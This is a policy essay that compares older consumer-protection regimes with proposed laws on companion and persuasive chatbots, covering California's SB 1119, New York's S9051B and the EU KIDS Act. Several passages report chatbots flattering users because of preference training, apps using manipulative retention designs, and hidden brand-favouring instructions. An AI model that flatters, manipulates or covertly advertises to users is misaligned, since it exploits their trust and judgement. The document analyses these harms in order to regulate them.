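# What rules for children's advertising, subliminal messages, gambling machines and psychoactive drugs can teach the regulation of conversational AI

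## What the four regimes regulate, and what conversational AI does

Governments regulate most consumer products because the products can injure people or because sellers can cheat on quality. They limit a smaller group because of how the products affect what buyers want, believe or keep doing. This group includes advertising to children, subliminal messages, gambling machines and psychoactive drugs. Some legislators now want to add conversational AI (chatbots that hold open-ended dialogue with a person in text or speech).

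People who buy a product usually want it, and liberal governments usually leave willing buyers and sellers alone. Each of the four older regimes rests on a rationale for intervening anyway, and relies on an enforcement tool such as a ban, a licence or a product test. A regime's rationale may apply to chatbots even if its enforcement tool would not work on them. For example, a legislator might think that chatbots hook some users much as gambling machines do, but doubt that an inspector could test a chatbot the way an inspector tests a gambling machine.

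### Four products and the rules for them

Rules on children's advertising cover commercial messages for an audience too young to judge them. Adults can see that someone is trying to persuade them and discount the message accordingly, an ability that advertising researchers call persuasion knowledge. A small child may take the same advert for information or entertainment, so the child's freedom to ignore it is a weak defence of the advert. The rules mainly ban or restrict advertising according to the age of the audience. Quebec, for instance, forbids commercial advertising directed at children under 13.

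A subliminal message is a word, image or sound too brief or too faint for the audience to notice. The rationale for regulating such messages is that they may still influence people by bypassing their awareness and reasoning. Adults are as vulnerable as children, because nobody can discount a message they do not know they received. Regulators ban the technique, generally without asking whether a particular message had any effect.

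Gambling machines operate openly. The player puts in a stake, watches the reels and usually knows that the house comes out ahead. The concern is that some people play longer than they meant to and lose more than they can afford, and that the machine's design contributes to this. Regulators therefore use design limits, which are legal caps or bans on specified features, such as the speed of play or the size of the stake.

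A psychoactive drug alters mood, perception or behaviour by acting on brain chemistry. Buyers cannot tell by looking at a pill whether it is safe or whether they will be able to stop taking it, and they may find out too late. Governments regulate medicines mainly through pre-market approval, which bars the maker from selling a product until a regulator accepts evidence of its safety. Drug regulation is the least consistent of the four regimes. Most governments prohibit heroin outside medicine, let doctors prescribe antidepressants and let supermarkets sell coffee, and pharmacology alone does not explain why they treat these substances differently.

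| Regime | Worry | Rationale | Main tool | Nearest case in conversational AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising to children | Children take a sales pitch for information or play | The buyer lacks persuasion knowledge | Ban or restriction by age of audience | A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's toy to a nine-year-old |
| Subliminal messages | A message works although nobody notices it | Bypassing | Ban on the technique | A chatbot with hidden instructions to favour one brand |
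| Gambling machines | Players cannot stop when they want to | The design weakens self-control and causes losses | Design limits | Levels, rewards and reminders that draw a user back to a chat |
| Psychoactive drugs | Harm and dependence that buyers cannot foresee | The buyer cannot judge the risk | Pre-market approval | A companion app whose maker never tested it on lonely users |

### Direct and indirect routes into the mind

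Lawyers and philosophers who ask what is wrong with tampering with a mind often begin with how the influence reaches it. "Crimes Against Minds" (2014), in which the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue for a legal right to mental self-determination, draws the usual distinction between indirect and direct interventions. Ligthart quotes their definitions in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025). An indirect intervention is a stimulus that a person perceives through the senses, consciously or not, and that then passes through psychological processes. All conscious communication is indirect in this sense, including an argument for giving up meat. A direct intervention, such as an antidepressant, reaches the brain by another route and works mainly through chemical or physical processes.

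The distinction is supposed to matter because it reflects how much control people have over an influence. Someone who hears an argument can question it before it settles into a belief. Someone shown a subliminal image has less opportunity to do so, and someone who has swallowed a drug has little or none. Control is therefore a matter of degree, and it does not always match the distinction between direct and indirect influence. A subliminal image is indirect on Bublitz and Merkel's definition, since it enters through the eyes, yet it bypasses awareness. They still count it as interference. Their examples, as Douglas and Forsberg report in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (2021), include subliminal images in an online shop and restaurant drinks spiked with an appetite stimulant.

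Douglas and Forsberg add an example meant to show that the mind deserves protection separate from the body's. A barista thinks a regular customer looks low and slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into his coffee. Another barista thinks a customer looks wheezy and slips him an asthma medicine. The drugs intrude on the body to about the same degree, but giving the antidepressant seems a more serious wrong, or at least a different one. The way an effect is produced also seems to matter. Spiking someone's drink to make them retch infringes their bodily integrity, but making them retch by telling a disgusting story does not. Similarly, a persuasive argument may change a mind a great deal without infringing anything. Douglas and Forsberg offer these points in favour of a legal right, but say they are not convinced that the case for one succeeds.

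The philosopher Neil Levy defends the parity principle against Bublitz and Merkel. On this principle, what matters morally is how changing a mind affects the person, not the means used. Levy argues that an indirect influence, which the mind processes psychologically, can damage self-control as much as a direct one, and that some direct interventions are harmless. He also holds that, for the foreseeable future, indirect influences threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones. If he is right, the distinction between them fails even as a rule of thumb, because it directs regulators towards the rarer danger.

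*What (if anything) morally separates environmental from neurochemical behavioral interventions?* (Ivanković, 2023) imagines two rival restaurants. One repaints its walls from a blue that dulls hunger to a red that stirs it. The other gives customers free drinks containing a very small dose of ghrelin, which increases appetite. Many readers will object more to the drink. But if the menu disclosed the ghrelin, much of the objection would disappear even though the chemical would act in the same way, which suggests that secrecy accounts for much of the objection. On the other hand, customers can decline the drink more easily than they can avoid the walls.

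European human rights law does not make directness a condition of protection either. Threats and defamation are indirect, but the European Court of Human Rights has accepted that they can infringe a person's psychological integrity. Ligthart concludes that directness should not decide whether the right applies, though it may help to decide whether an interference is justified. That seems about right for consumer products too. How directly a product influences someone is evidence of how much control they keep, but a regulator still has to look at the effect.

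Drugs are the only one of the four regulated products that is direct in the strict sense. Adverts, subliminal images and gambling machines all work through the eyes and ears, as chatbots do. Three of the four regimes therefore already govern sights and sounds, so "a chatbot only produces words" is a poor objection to regulation, though whether words deserve more protection than spinning reels is a question about free speech. But people who call chatbots a digital drug are claiming that the two have similar effects, and they should provide evidence for that claim.

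### Persuasive AI and companion chatbots

Two uses of conversational AI cause most of the concern. The first is persuasive AI, which is conversational AI used to change a person's beliefs, votes or purchases. For example, a political campaign might put a chatbot on its website and instruct it to find out what an undecided voter cares about, then argue for the candidate in those terms. The voter may know who runs the site, but unlike a leaflet, the chatbot adapts its case for the candidate to each reply.

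A companion chatbot is one that users treat as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika, among the best known, is one of five apps that Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues examined in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). A new Replika user answers a long questionnaire about their wishes and mental health, and then designs a single character, which appears as an animated figure in a room of its own. The app's store description offers it as a possible "romantic partner or mentor".

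One product can combine the two uses. If a user has confided in such a character every night for a year, and the character then recommends a mattress or a political candidate, the companion has become persuasive AI that draws on a year of trust. General assistants are moving towards the same combination from a different starting point. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes assistants, pictured as fuzzy coloured characters, that "learn what matters to you", look for a better deal on an internet bill and start a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI presents all this as service to the user, and nothing in the announcement suggests otherwise, but the product does combine a persona, knowledge of the user and a part in the user's shopping.

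A chatbot can become a companion without being sold as one. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas describes using ChatGPT to understand school subjects and, before a chemistry test, repeatedly asking it, "Will I be OK?" A law that covered only apps marketed as companions would miss this use. Legal scholars have not agreed on how to categorize AI companions. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, possible categories include consumer product, online platform, medical tool and something like a relationship. Clare Huntington, a family law scholar, argues for the last, reasoning that users experience these systems as relationships and become vulnerable through their attachment.

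### How chatbots come to please and keep their users

Training is part of the explanation. A developer first trains a model to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. People then compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. This makes chatbots clearer and more polite. It can also make them flattering, even if no one at the company intends it, because people often prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them.

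Memory also makes a chatbot more useful and harder to leave, because it can bring stored facts about the user into later conversations, and a rival product would start without them. A human-like persona adds to this effect. Replika keeps a "diary" for its character, which helps suggest that the character goes on living while the app is closed.

An app funded by advertising earns more the longer it holds users' attention. One funded by a flat subscription earns more when users renew, so its seller has a strong reason to make them reluctant to cancel, but less reason to prolong any one conversation, because each reply uses computing power. The companion apps use both advertising and subscriptions. HiWaifu, another of the five, plays a full-screen video advert whenever the user opens a chat and shows a prompt to talk to similar characters whenever the user closes one. Linky sets daily tasks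 and has a games section with miniature slot machines, which makes the comparison with gambling almost literal in this case.

Rauh and colleagues chose the five apps with the most users from a list of more than 130 and followed a script in each, signing up, exploring without paying, then subscribing and cancelling. For the later stages, two researchers independently marked each app's dark patterns, which are interface features that steer users towards the seller's benefit and against their own. They counted 87 instances of just one kind, in which the app misled users or hid or delayed information they needed, and disagreed about only four. The sessions were short and the accounts were new, so the study shows what the apps present to customers but not how months of use affect them.

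All this does not necessarily make chatbots irresistible. In a national survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, reported in Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". When asked which one platform they could not live without, 4% of the young people named ChatGPT, while 32% of the teenagers named YouTube. Many of them may regard a chatbot as a practical tool, like a word processor.

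### How many people use them, and for what

ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, and more than 100 million paying subscribers across its personal and business plans, Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Most people do not go to chatbots for company, but many do seek emotional support from them. In a February 2026 survey of American adults, 42% said they used chatbots to search for information and about one in ten for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support.

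Figures for teenagers vary widely. *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in the autumn of 2025, found that 16% said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A year later, NPR reported on a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Use may well have grown in between, but the JED category is also far broader and could include a student who feels overwhelmed and asks for help putting homework in order. Neither survey's figures measure how many teenagers have a chatbot as a friend.

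The surveys agree more about age. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet Common Sense Media found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds used AI. Among teenagers, 77% had used it in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 people aged 11 to 17 in France, which found that 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions. Among the young people who used companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose chatbots. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction. The gap between the two kinds of product may be more informative than either figure.

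### Where the positions divide

Someone who wants to extend one of the four regimes to chatbots, or none of them, has to take a view on three questions:

1. Does the influence of a chatbot bypass the user's judgement, or does it work by giving that judgement something to weigh?
2. Does use cause harm and emotional dependence, meaning a reliance on the chatbot for support that the user finds hard to reduce and that costs them elsewhere in life?
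3. Can officials enforce the rules?

If chatbots persuade adults mostly with facts and reasons, a ban modelled on the rules for subliminal messages would cover little of what they do. Protecting children could still be justified, because a child may be unable to weigh facts and reasons that an adult weighs easily. Rules like those for gambling machines and drugs do not depend on hidden influence, but they do require evidence that the product itself does damage, not merely that unhappy people are drawn to it. All four approaches would be difficult to enforce on chatbots. An inspector can time the spin of a gambling machine and expect the next machine of that type to behave the same way, whereas a chatbot composes a different conversation for each user, and its developer may replace the underlying model within months.

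## The case for protecting children, as advertising rules do

A seller's attempt to persuade a buyer is fair only if the buyer can recognize it. Children's advertising rules are based on the premise that small children cannot recognize such attempts. People who want to extend those rules to conversational AI argue that a child talking to a friendly chatbot is in the same position, or a worse one.

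### What children understand about persuasion

The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the underlying theory in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). They argue that people draw on three kinds of knowledge when someone tries to persuade them. A woman buying a used car has topic knowledge about cars, agent knowledge about the salesman and what he wants, and persuasion knowledge about sales tactics and how to respond to them. When he mentions that another customer is coming at four o'clock, she may take this as a fact about demand. Once she recognises the remark as a way of hurrying her, its meaning changes for her, and she can discount it, think less of him, or use his eagerness to bargain.

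People learn all this by dealing with sellers, watching others deal with them and talking about it, and they keep learning as adults. Anyone can therefore be a novice when a tactic is new, but small children are novices at nearly all of this.

In 2004 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed research on how children come to understand advertising. In the first step it described, children learn to tell adverts from programmes, which they do not do consistently before the age of about four or five. In the second, they grasp that adverts are meant to persuade, which most do not before about seven or eight. A five-year-old may notice that adverts are shorter and funnier than cartoons but still believe that they exist to tell people about toys. A mature understanding also requires knowing that the advertiser's interests differ from the viewer's, that the message will be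 biased, and that a biased message should be interpreted differently from a neutral one. The task force recommended restricting advertising aimed at children under eight.

Later research gives little support to the idea that children are safe once they can spot an advert. Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper reasoned in *Does Advertising Literacy Mediate the Effects of Advertising on Children?* (2006) that if understanding protected children, food advertising should affect teenagers less than it affects young children. In the studies they reviewed, teenagers were not less affected. Victoria Mallinckrodt and Dick Mizerski (2007) had Australian children aged five to eight play an online game built around the breakfast cereal Froot Loops. The players came to prefer the cereal to its rivals, and those who understood the game's purpose were no less affected than those who did not.

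Esther Rozendaal and colleagues offered an explanation in *Reconsidering Advertising Literacy as a Defense Against Advertising Effects* (2011): children can understand advertising without using what they know. To resist an advert, a child has to stop, recall what adverts are for and apply this to the one on the screen, while enjoying it. A ten-year-old who can explain advertising in a classroom may do none of this during a game. If that is right, labels protect children less than rules that remove the advert.

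### What happened when governments acted

The United States made the first large-scale attempt to restrict advertising to children, and it failed. In February 1978 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed to ban all television advertising to audiences that included a significant share of children too young to understand its selling purpose. For older children, they would have banned adverts for the sugary foods that did most harm to teeth, and required the makers of other sugary foods to pay for nutritional messages. Food companies, toy makers and broadcasters fought the plan, and the *Washington Post* accused the agency in an editorial of becoming a "national nanny". Congress let the FTC's funding lapse briefly in 1980, then passed a law that barred it from using unfairness as the basis for this rule or any substantially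 similar one.

The staff's closing report of 1981 still accepted that children under six could not understand what adverts were for. But these children watched much of their television alongside older people, so a ban limited to programmes for the very young would have missed most of the adverts they saw, and a broader ban would have taken adverts away from adults. This problem is smaller for chatbots, because an account usually has one user, whose age the operator may know or estimate, though how reliably is disputed. Even so, an FTC rule declaring it unfair to advertise to children through chatbots would probably face the objection that Congress had forbidden such rules in the 1980 law.

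Quebec's ban on commercial advertising to under-13s took effect the same year the American proposal collapsed. To decide whether an advert is directed at children, officials look at the product, how the advert presents it, and when and where the advert appears. A toy company can still advertise its toys to parents. Irwin Toy challenged the ban as a breach of free expression, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it three to two in 1989.

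The majority agreed with Irwin Toy that the Canadian constitution protected its adverts, then considered whether Quebec had justified restricting them. Relying on the FTC's closing report, it found that television advertising to young children was "per se manipulative". The evidence was more mixed for children between seven and twelve, but the majority held that a legislature could protect more than the most clearly vulnerable group if it drew the line reasonably. The judges also gave weight to the fact that advertisers could still reach parents. The dissenting judges thought Quebec had not shown enough harm to justify a total prohibition.

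In *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children* (2011), Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis tested whether Quebec's ban reduced fast-food purchases. They used surveys of Canadian household spending from 1984 to 1992 to compare Quebec with Ontario, French speakers with English speakers, and families that had children with those that didn't. The ban should have affected French-speaking families with children in Quebec most, because English-speaking children there could watch channels from outside the province. Dhar and Baylis estimated that the ban made an affected household 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week, though households that did buy it spent about as much as before. They estimated the total reduction in fast-food spending at about US$88 million a year.

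This is unusually good evidence for an advertising rule, since the comparison removes any general difference between provinces, language groups, or parents and non-parents. But the data begin four years after the ban, so Dhar and Baylis could not check whether these families already bought less fast food before it. Lower spending also shows only that the ban reduced sales, not that unfair persuasion had caused the earlier purchases.

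American broadcasting law is narrower. Since 1974 the Federal Communications Commission has forbidden "host selling", in which a character from a children's programme promotes a product during the programme or in the breaks next to it. Fred Flintstone may not advertise cereal during or next to *The Flintstones*, but he may during other shows. In *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (1988), the communication researcher Dale Kunkel showed children aged four to five and seven to eight the same adverts, either next to a cartoon with the same characters or next to a different one. When the characters matched, both age groups found it harder to tell the advert from the cartoon, and the older children also responded more favourably to the product. The Commission later extended the rule to websites, so a children's programme may not display the address of a site where its characters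 sell things.

The United Kingdom went in the other direction in January 2026, with a rule that covers far more than children's programmes. It bans adverts for less healthy food and drink on television before 9 p.m., and paid adverts for them online at any hour. The rule applies to identifiable products that fail a nutritional test, and exempts small companies and adverts that promote only a brand. Because the online ban keeps the adverts from adults too, it protects children without anybody having to find out which viewers are children. Restricting adults in this way is easier to defend for food adverts than it would be for conversations with AI.

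### The companion as host seller

A companion chatbot that recommends a product to a child does what the host-selling rule forbids, and does it more effectively than a cartoon character could. Unlike Fred Flintstone, it can call the child by name, and it may also remember that the child has no one to sit with at lunch. If the child says that the toy is too expensive, the chatbot can suggest asking for it at Christmas. The conversation is also private, so a parent in the next room hears no jingle that might alert them to the advertising.

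Advertising inside chatbots also removes the boundary between adverts and other content, on which older rules depend. American television broadcasters must clearly mark advertising breaks for child audiences. In a chat, a chatbot that has just explained fractions may then mention a brand of calculator in the same tone and typeface. On Friestad and Wright's model, the child would have to notice that a reply had become a persuasion tactic, though it looked no different. By contrast, the full-screen video adverts in the companion app HiWaifu are irritating but recognisable as adverts.

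Advertising also gives the operator a reason to deepen the relationship. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put adverts on the free version of ChatGPT. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, argues that the company then gains more than users' attention from emotional connection, because a chatbot that seems to care draws out more of the personal details that make adverts easier to target. The operator of a companion chatbot can build users' trust itself, whereas an advertiser on children's television has to buy the trust that a cartoon has built up.

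OpenAI said at the time that it would label adverts, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not show them to users it knew or predicted to be under 18. That is close to a voluntary version of Quebec's ban, with a higher age limit. Goutbeek doubts that such promises last, and points to Facebook's early assurances about users' control over their data. The host-selling analogy still needs testing, because Kunkel's subjects watched cartoons. Unlike a cartoon, a chatbot can answer when a child asks, "Is that an advert?", so children might in principle learn to recognise this kind of selling faster.

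### California

American state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). California's first law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and did little specifically for children. It required operators who knew a user was a minor to disclose that the user was talking to AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a second law replaces those three duties with a much longer set.

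That second law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general assistants. Operators must either establish each user's age or treat every user as a child, defined as anyone under 18.

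The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces in full, requires reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour towards children. Six concern the child's relationship with the chatbot, which must not claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, express romantic interest, claim a special understanding of the child, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, flatter excessively, or discourage breaks and press the child to return. Another six deal with dangers such as encouraging self-harm, offering unapproved medical treatment, producing sexual material, and urging a child to hide their use or keep health worries from adults. Only two concern money, and these forbid the chatbot to present gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going, or to carry adverts in conversation that break the law's separate advertising rules.

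Those rules are weaker than one might expect from a law for children. An operator may not choose adverts by tracking a child across other websites or by using personal information from the chat. But it may show "age-appropriate contextual advertising" based on the child's age, rough location and device, and on any interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. It must label the adverts clearly and may not use this information to build a profile. The ban on improper adverts in conversation does not cover recommendations that a user explicitly asks for.

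A nine-year-old who tells a companion about wanting a toy dinosaur may therefore see a labelled advert for one a moment later. Quebec would forbid that advert. The California law also has no general ban on host selling, and requires only the label to separate the companion's persona from the advert. Children's protection therefore depends mostly on a label that, evidence suggests, young children often cannot use. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would go further than California by prohibiting AI providers from targeting advertising at children. It would also prohibit them from selling or sharing children's personal information.

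SB 1119 is stricter about habits of use. By default, a child gets no notifications and is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Memory of earlier conversations is also off, though an operator may turn it on for users aged 16 and 17 if effective safeguards are in place. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. This last rule matters because many parents don't fully know how much their children use AI. In the French survey that Galissaire describes, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI tools at least weekly, while their parents' answers implied only 26%.

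Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The law also requires risk assessments before release and, later, independent audits. Both requirements draw more on drug regulation than on advertising law.

### New York

New York's law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It relies on prohibitions alone, with no audits and no parental settings. The text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars operators from providing twelve "unsafe" features to minors. A chatbot may not:

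1. suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions
2. claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
3. present its output as its own opinion or as an emotional appeal, even on request
4. flatter the user or behave sycophantically
5. raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response
6. use health information or personal matters that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session
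7. deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors through any further feature that the attorney general identifies by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourage secrecy about the chats, isolation, or a refusal to seek help
11. put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
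12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material.

The law covers almost any chatbot that responds adaptively in ordinary language, apart from narrow tools such as customer service bots and systems for a company's own staff. The operator must withhold these features from each user until it has checked that the user is an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

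Its definition of deception comes close to the older rationale. An output counts as deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", so the standard is what a child, rather than a sensible adult, would believe. Several other items go well beyond deception. Read literally, the third would stop a chatbot from telling a child which of two poems it prefers, and the second might stop a maths program from calling itself the child's tutor. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. The Business Council warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier version, that the bill would in effect ban minors from tools they increasingly need.

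The fifth item has a drawback that its supporters may not have wanted. A cautious operator might train its chatbot not to ask how a child is feeling when the child mentions in passing that they have stopped eating lunch, though a good teacher would ask.

### Congress and the European Union

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in October 2025, takes the simplest course, a ban by age. As introduced, the bill would forbid companies to offer AI companions to anyone under 18 and require chatbot operators to verify every user's age by something better than a typed date of birth. At the start of each conversation and every thirty minutes after that, all chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human. Companies could be fined up to $100,000 for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Quebec's law also sets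 a ban by age, but it bans only advertising, while the GUARD Act would ban the product itself. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that such blanket bans cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The act would set a minimum age for social media but impose design duties on chatbots instead. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

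*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the relevant duties in Article 14. Providers of AI companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before release and, unless they are small firms, keep monitoring afterwards. A social network or game could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

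Roeingh thinks the test of emotional dependence will be hard to apply. If a companion chatbot tells a child that it missed them and promises always to be there, neither remark looks harmful alone, and any harm may take months to appear. The provider must predict that harm for ten-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds alike. Article 14 also does not expressly cover training, which is one source of a chatbot's agreeableness.

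Article 14 would also stop chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, unless safety requires it. The Commission argues that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Memory also makes a companion seem like someone who knows the child. Roeingh raises the objection that a child who spoke of suicide last night may open a new conversation this morning, and a chatbot with no memory of the first will lack the most important context for the second.

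The three laws handle this case differently. The European proposal has its safety exception, and California's definition of memory excludes information necessary to keep the child safe. New York's limit has no such exception, so as worded it would stop a chatbot from using last night's disclosure even to respond more carefully. The exceptions are hard to apply, because a provider cannot always tell in advance which remarks will matter for safety. A child's complaint about a coach may look trivial until the child has made it three times. A provider that took the exception seriously would therefore have reason to keep a good deal, and the limit would restrict how the chatbot uses its memory more than what the company stores. The limit may still be worth having, because a chatbot that cannot mention what a child confided yesterday is less like a friend.

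### Selling to children and befriending them

Little in these laws concerns selling. Only two of California's fourteen items do, along with its advertising rules, and none of New York's twelve mentions adverts or purchases. When Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the New York bill, the State Senate's announcement said it targeted the ways chatbots "stimulate emotional connections with minors". A legislator who cited Quebec as a precedent for these laws would be using a ban on adverts to justify a ban on chatbots befriending minors.

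The rationale for advertising rules partly applies to AI companions. Friestad and Wright's model covers what people know about the persuader as well as the tactics. A child who believes that a companion feels lonely when the app is closed is mistaken about who, or what, is asking them to stay. The plea is a kind of persuasion even if nothing is on sale, because a company may profit if the child stays. Rules that stop a companion from claiming to be human, to have feelings or to share a unique bond with the child fit the advertising rationale well, because they remove a source of false beliefs that the child is badly placed to correct.

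The argument behind children's advertising rules gives much weaker support to time limits, silent notifications and restrictions on memory. Someone can understand what a chatbot is and still spend five hours a night with one. The 15-year-old in NPR's report who sought ChatGPT's reassurance before a test presumably knew that it was a program. Repeated notices that the user is talking to AI may help a young child, but a teenager will learn little from them, and the research on adverts suggests that such knowledge is often not enough protection anyway. Rules about how long and how often a child uses a chatbot need evidence of harm, as limits on gambling machines do. Rules against encouraging suicide or producing sexual material can be justified without a theory of persuasion.

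### Where childhood ends, and what adults lack

The American Psychological Association's task force put the important change in children's understanding of advertising at about age eight. Quebec drew its line at 13, and the chatbot laws draw theirs at 18, though the typical 16-year-old has known for years what an advert is. Supporters could reply, as the Supreme Court of Canada did, that a legislature may set its line above the age where the evidence is firmest. But Quebec's five-year gap is already a lot to justify on that argument, and the gap in the chatbot laws is ten years.

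They could argue instead that teenagers need protection because understanding persuasion does not protect them from it, as Livingstone and Helsper's review suggests. This fits the evidence better, but it is an awkward basis for a law that covers only children, because plenty of adults also understand persuasion and fail to resist it. A test of understanding would leave out teenagers, while a test of resistance would have no obvious age limit. Immaturity might be a separate reason to protect teenagers, since the law already treats them as worse than adults at controlling impulses and foreseeing consequences. But that argument is about self-control, and advertising rules for small children do not depend on it.

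The advertising rationale applies to adults only where they too fail to recognise persuasion. This sometimes happens with unfamiliar kinds of advert, even among adults with years of experience with advertising. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 American adults an online advert that was written and laid out as a news article and carried a disclosure. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers, and tested it on 179 people. The participants struggled to detect the adverts, and even preferred the responses that contained hidden ones.

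The remedy can be milder for adults. Those who can discount an advert once they recognise it need a clear sign that it is there. Consumer law against disguised advertising already requires one in many countries, though it would have to be better than the sign Wojdynski and Evans tested. Goutbeek goes further and proposes restricting adverts on AI products that people of any age use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. Persuasion knowledge alone cannot justify that restriction. A widower who sees the word "sponsored" beneath a mattress his AI companion recommends knows that he is looking at an advert. If he buys the mattress anyway because he trusts the companion, the case for protecting him has to rest on how that trust affects his judgement.

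## The case for banning covert influence, as subliminal messaging rules do

Subliminal messaging rules deal with influence that people cannot see, unlike an advertisement labelled "sponsored". People who want to extend these rules to conversational AI argue that hidden influence wrongs the person it targets even if it does no measurable harm.

A landlord who lets himself into a tenant's flat, touches nothing and leaves has wronged the tenant, even if the tenant never finds out. On this view, someone who slips a message past a person's awareness commits a similar trespass on their decisions. A regulator therefore needs to show only that the sender used the technique, not that sales rose or that anybody lost money.

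The argument needs narrowing, because people fail to notice much of what influences them. Shoppers rarely notice the slow music in a supermarket, and a ban on all unnoticed influence would cover that music and even interior decoration. Subliminal messages differ because people cannot detect them even by paying attention. A diner who wonders about the red walls in Ivanković's restaurant can look at them, but a viewer who suspects a flash lasting a third of a millisecond cannot see it, however closely they watch the screen.

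### The cinema experiment and the bans that followed

In September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, told reporters in New York that he had raised sales at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, by flashing messages about popcorn and Coca-Cola over the film without the audience noticing. He said a projector had flashed the messages every five seconds for six weeks, and that popcorn sales had risen by 58% and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. Vicary never published the data, and in 1962 he admitted to *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little to be meaningful. Researchers now generally think the claim was a publicity stunt and that the experiment may never have taken place.

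The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation tried the technique in 1958, as the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis recounts in *The Cargo-Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (1992). It flashed "Phone now" 352 times during a television programme, and telephone use did not rise. When it asked viewers to guess the message, nearly 500 wrote in and none guessed correctly. Almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about Vicary.

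Alarm about subliminal advertising persisted after the evidence that it worked no longer held up. Trade bodies for American broadcasters and British advertisers barred subliminal advertising in 1958. In 1973 an American television advert for a children's memory game flashed the words "Get it", and the complaints led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to issue a public notice in January 1974. The FCC declared subliminal broadcasts contrary to the public interest because, "whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive."

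The FCC has seldom had to act on the notice. In 2000 a Republican advert attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan showed the word "RATS", the last four letters of "bureaucrats", alone on the screen for a thirtieth of a second. The agency questioned television stations about it and closed the matter without a penalty.

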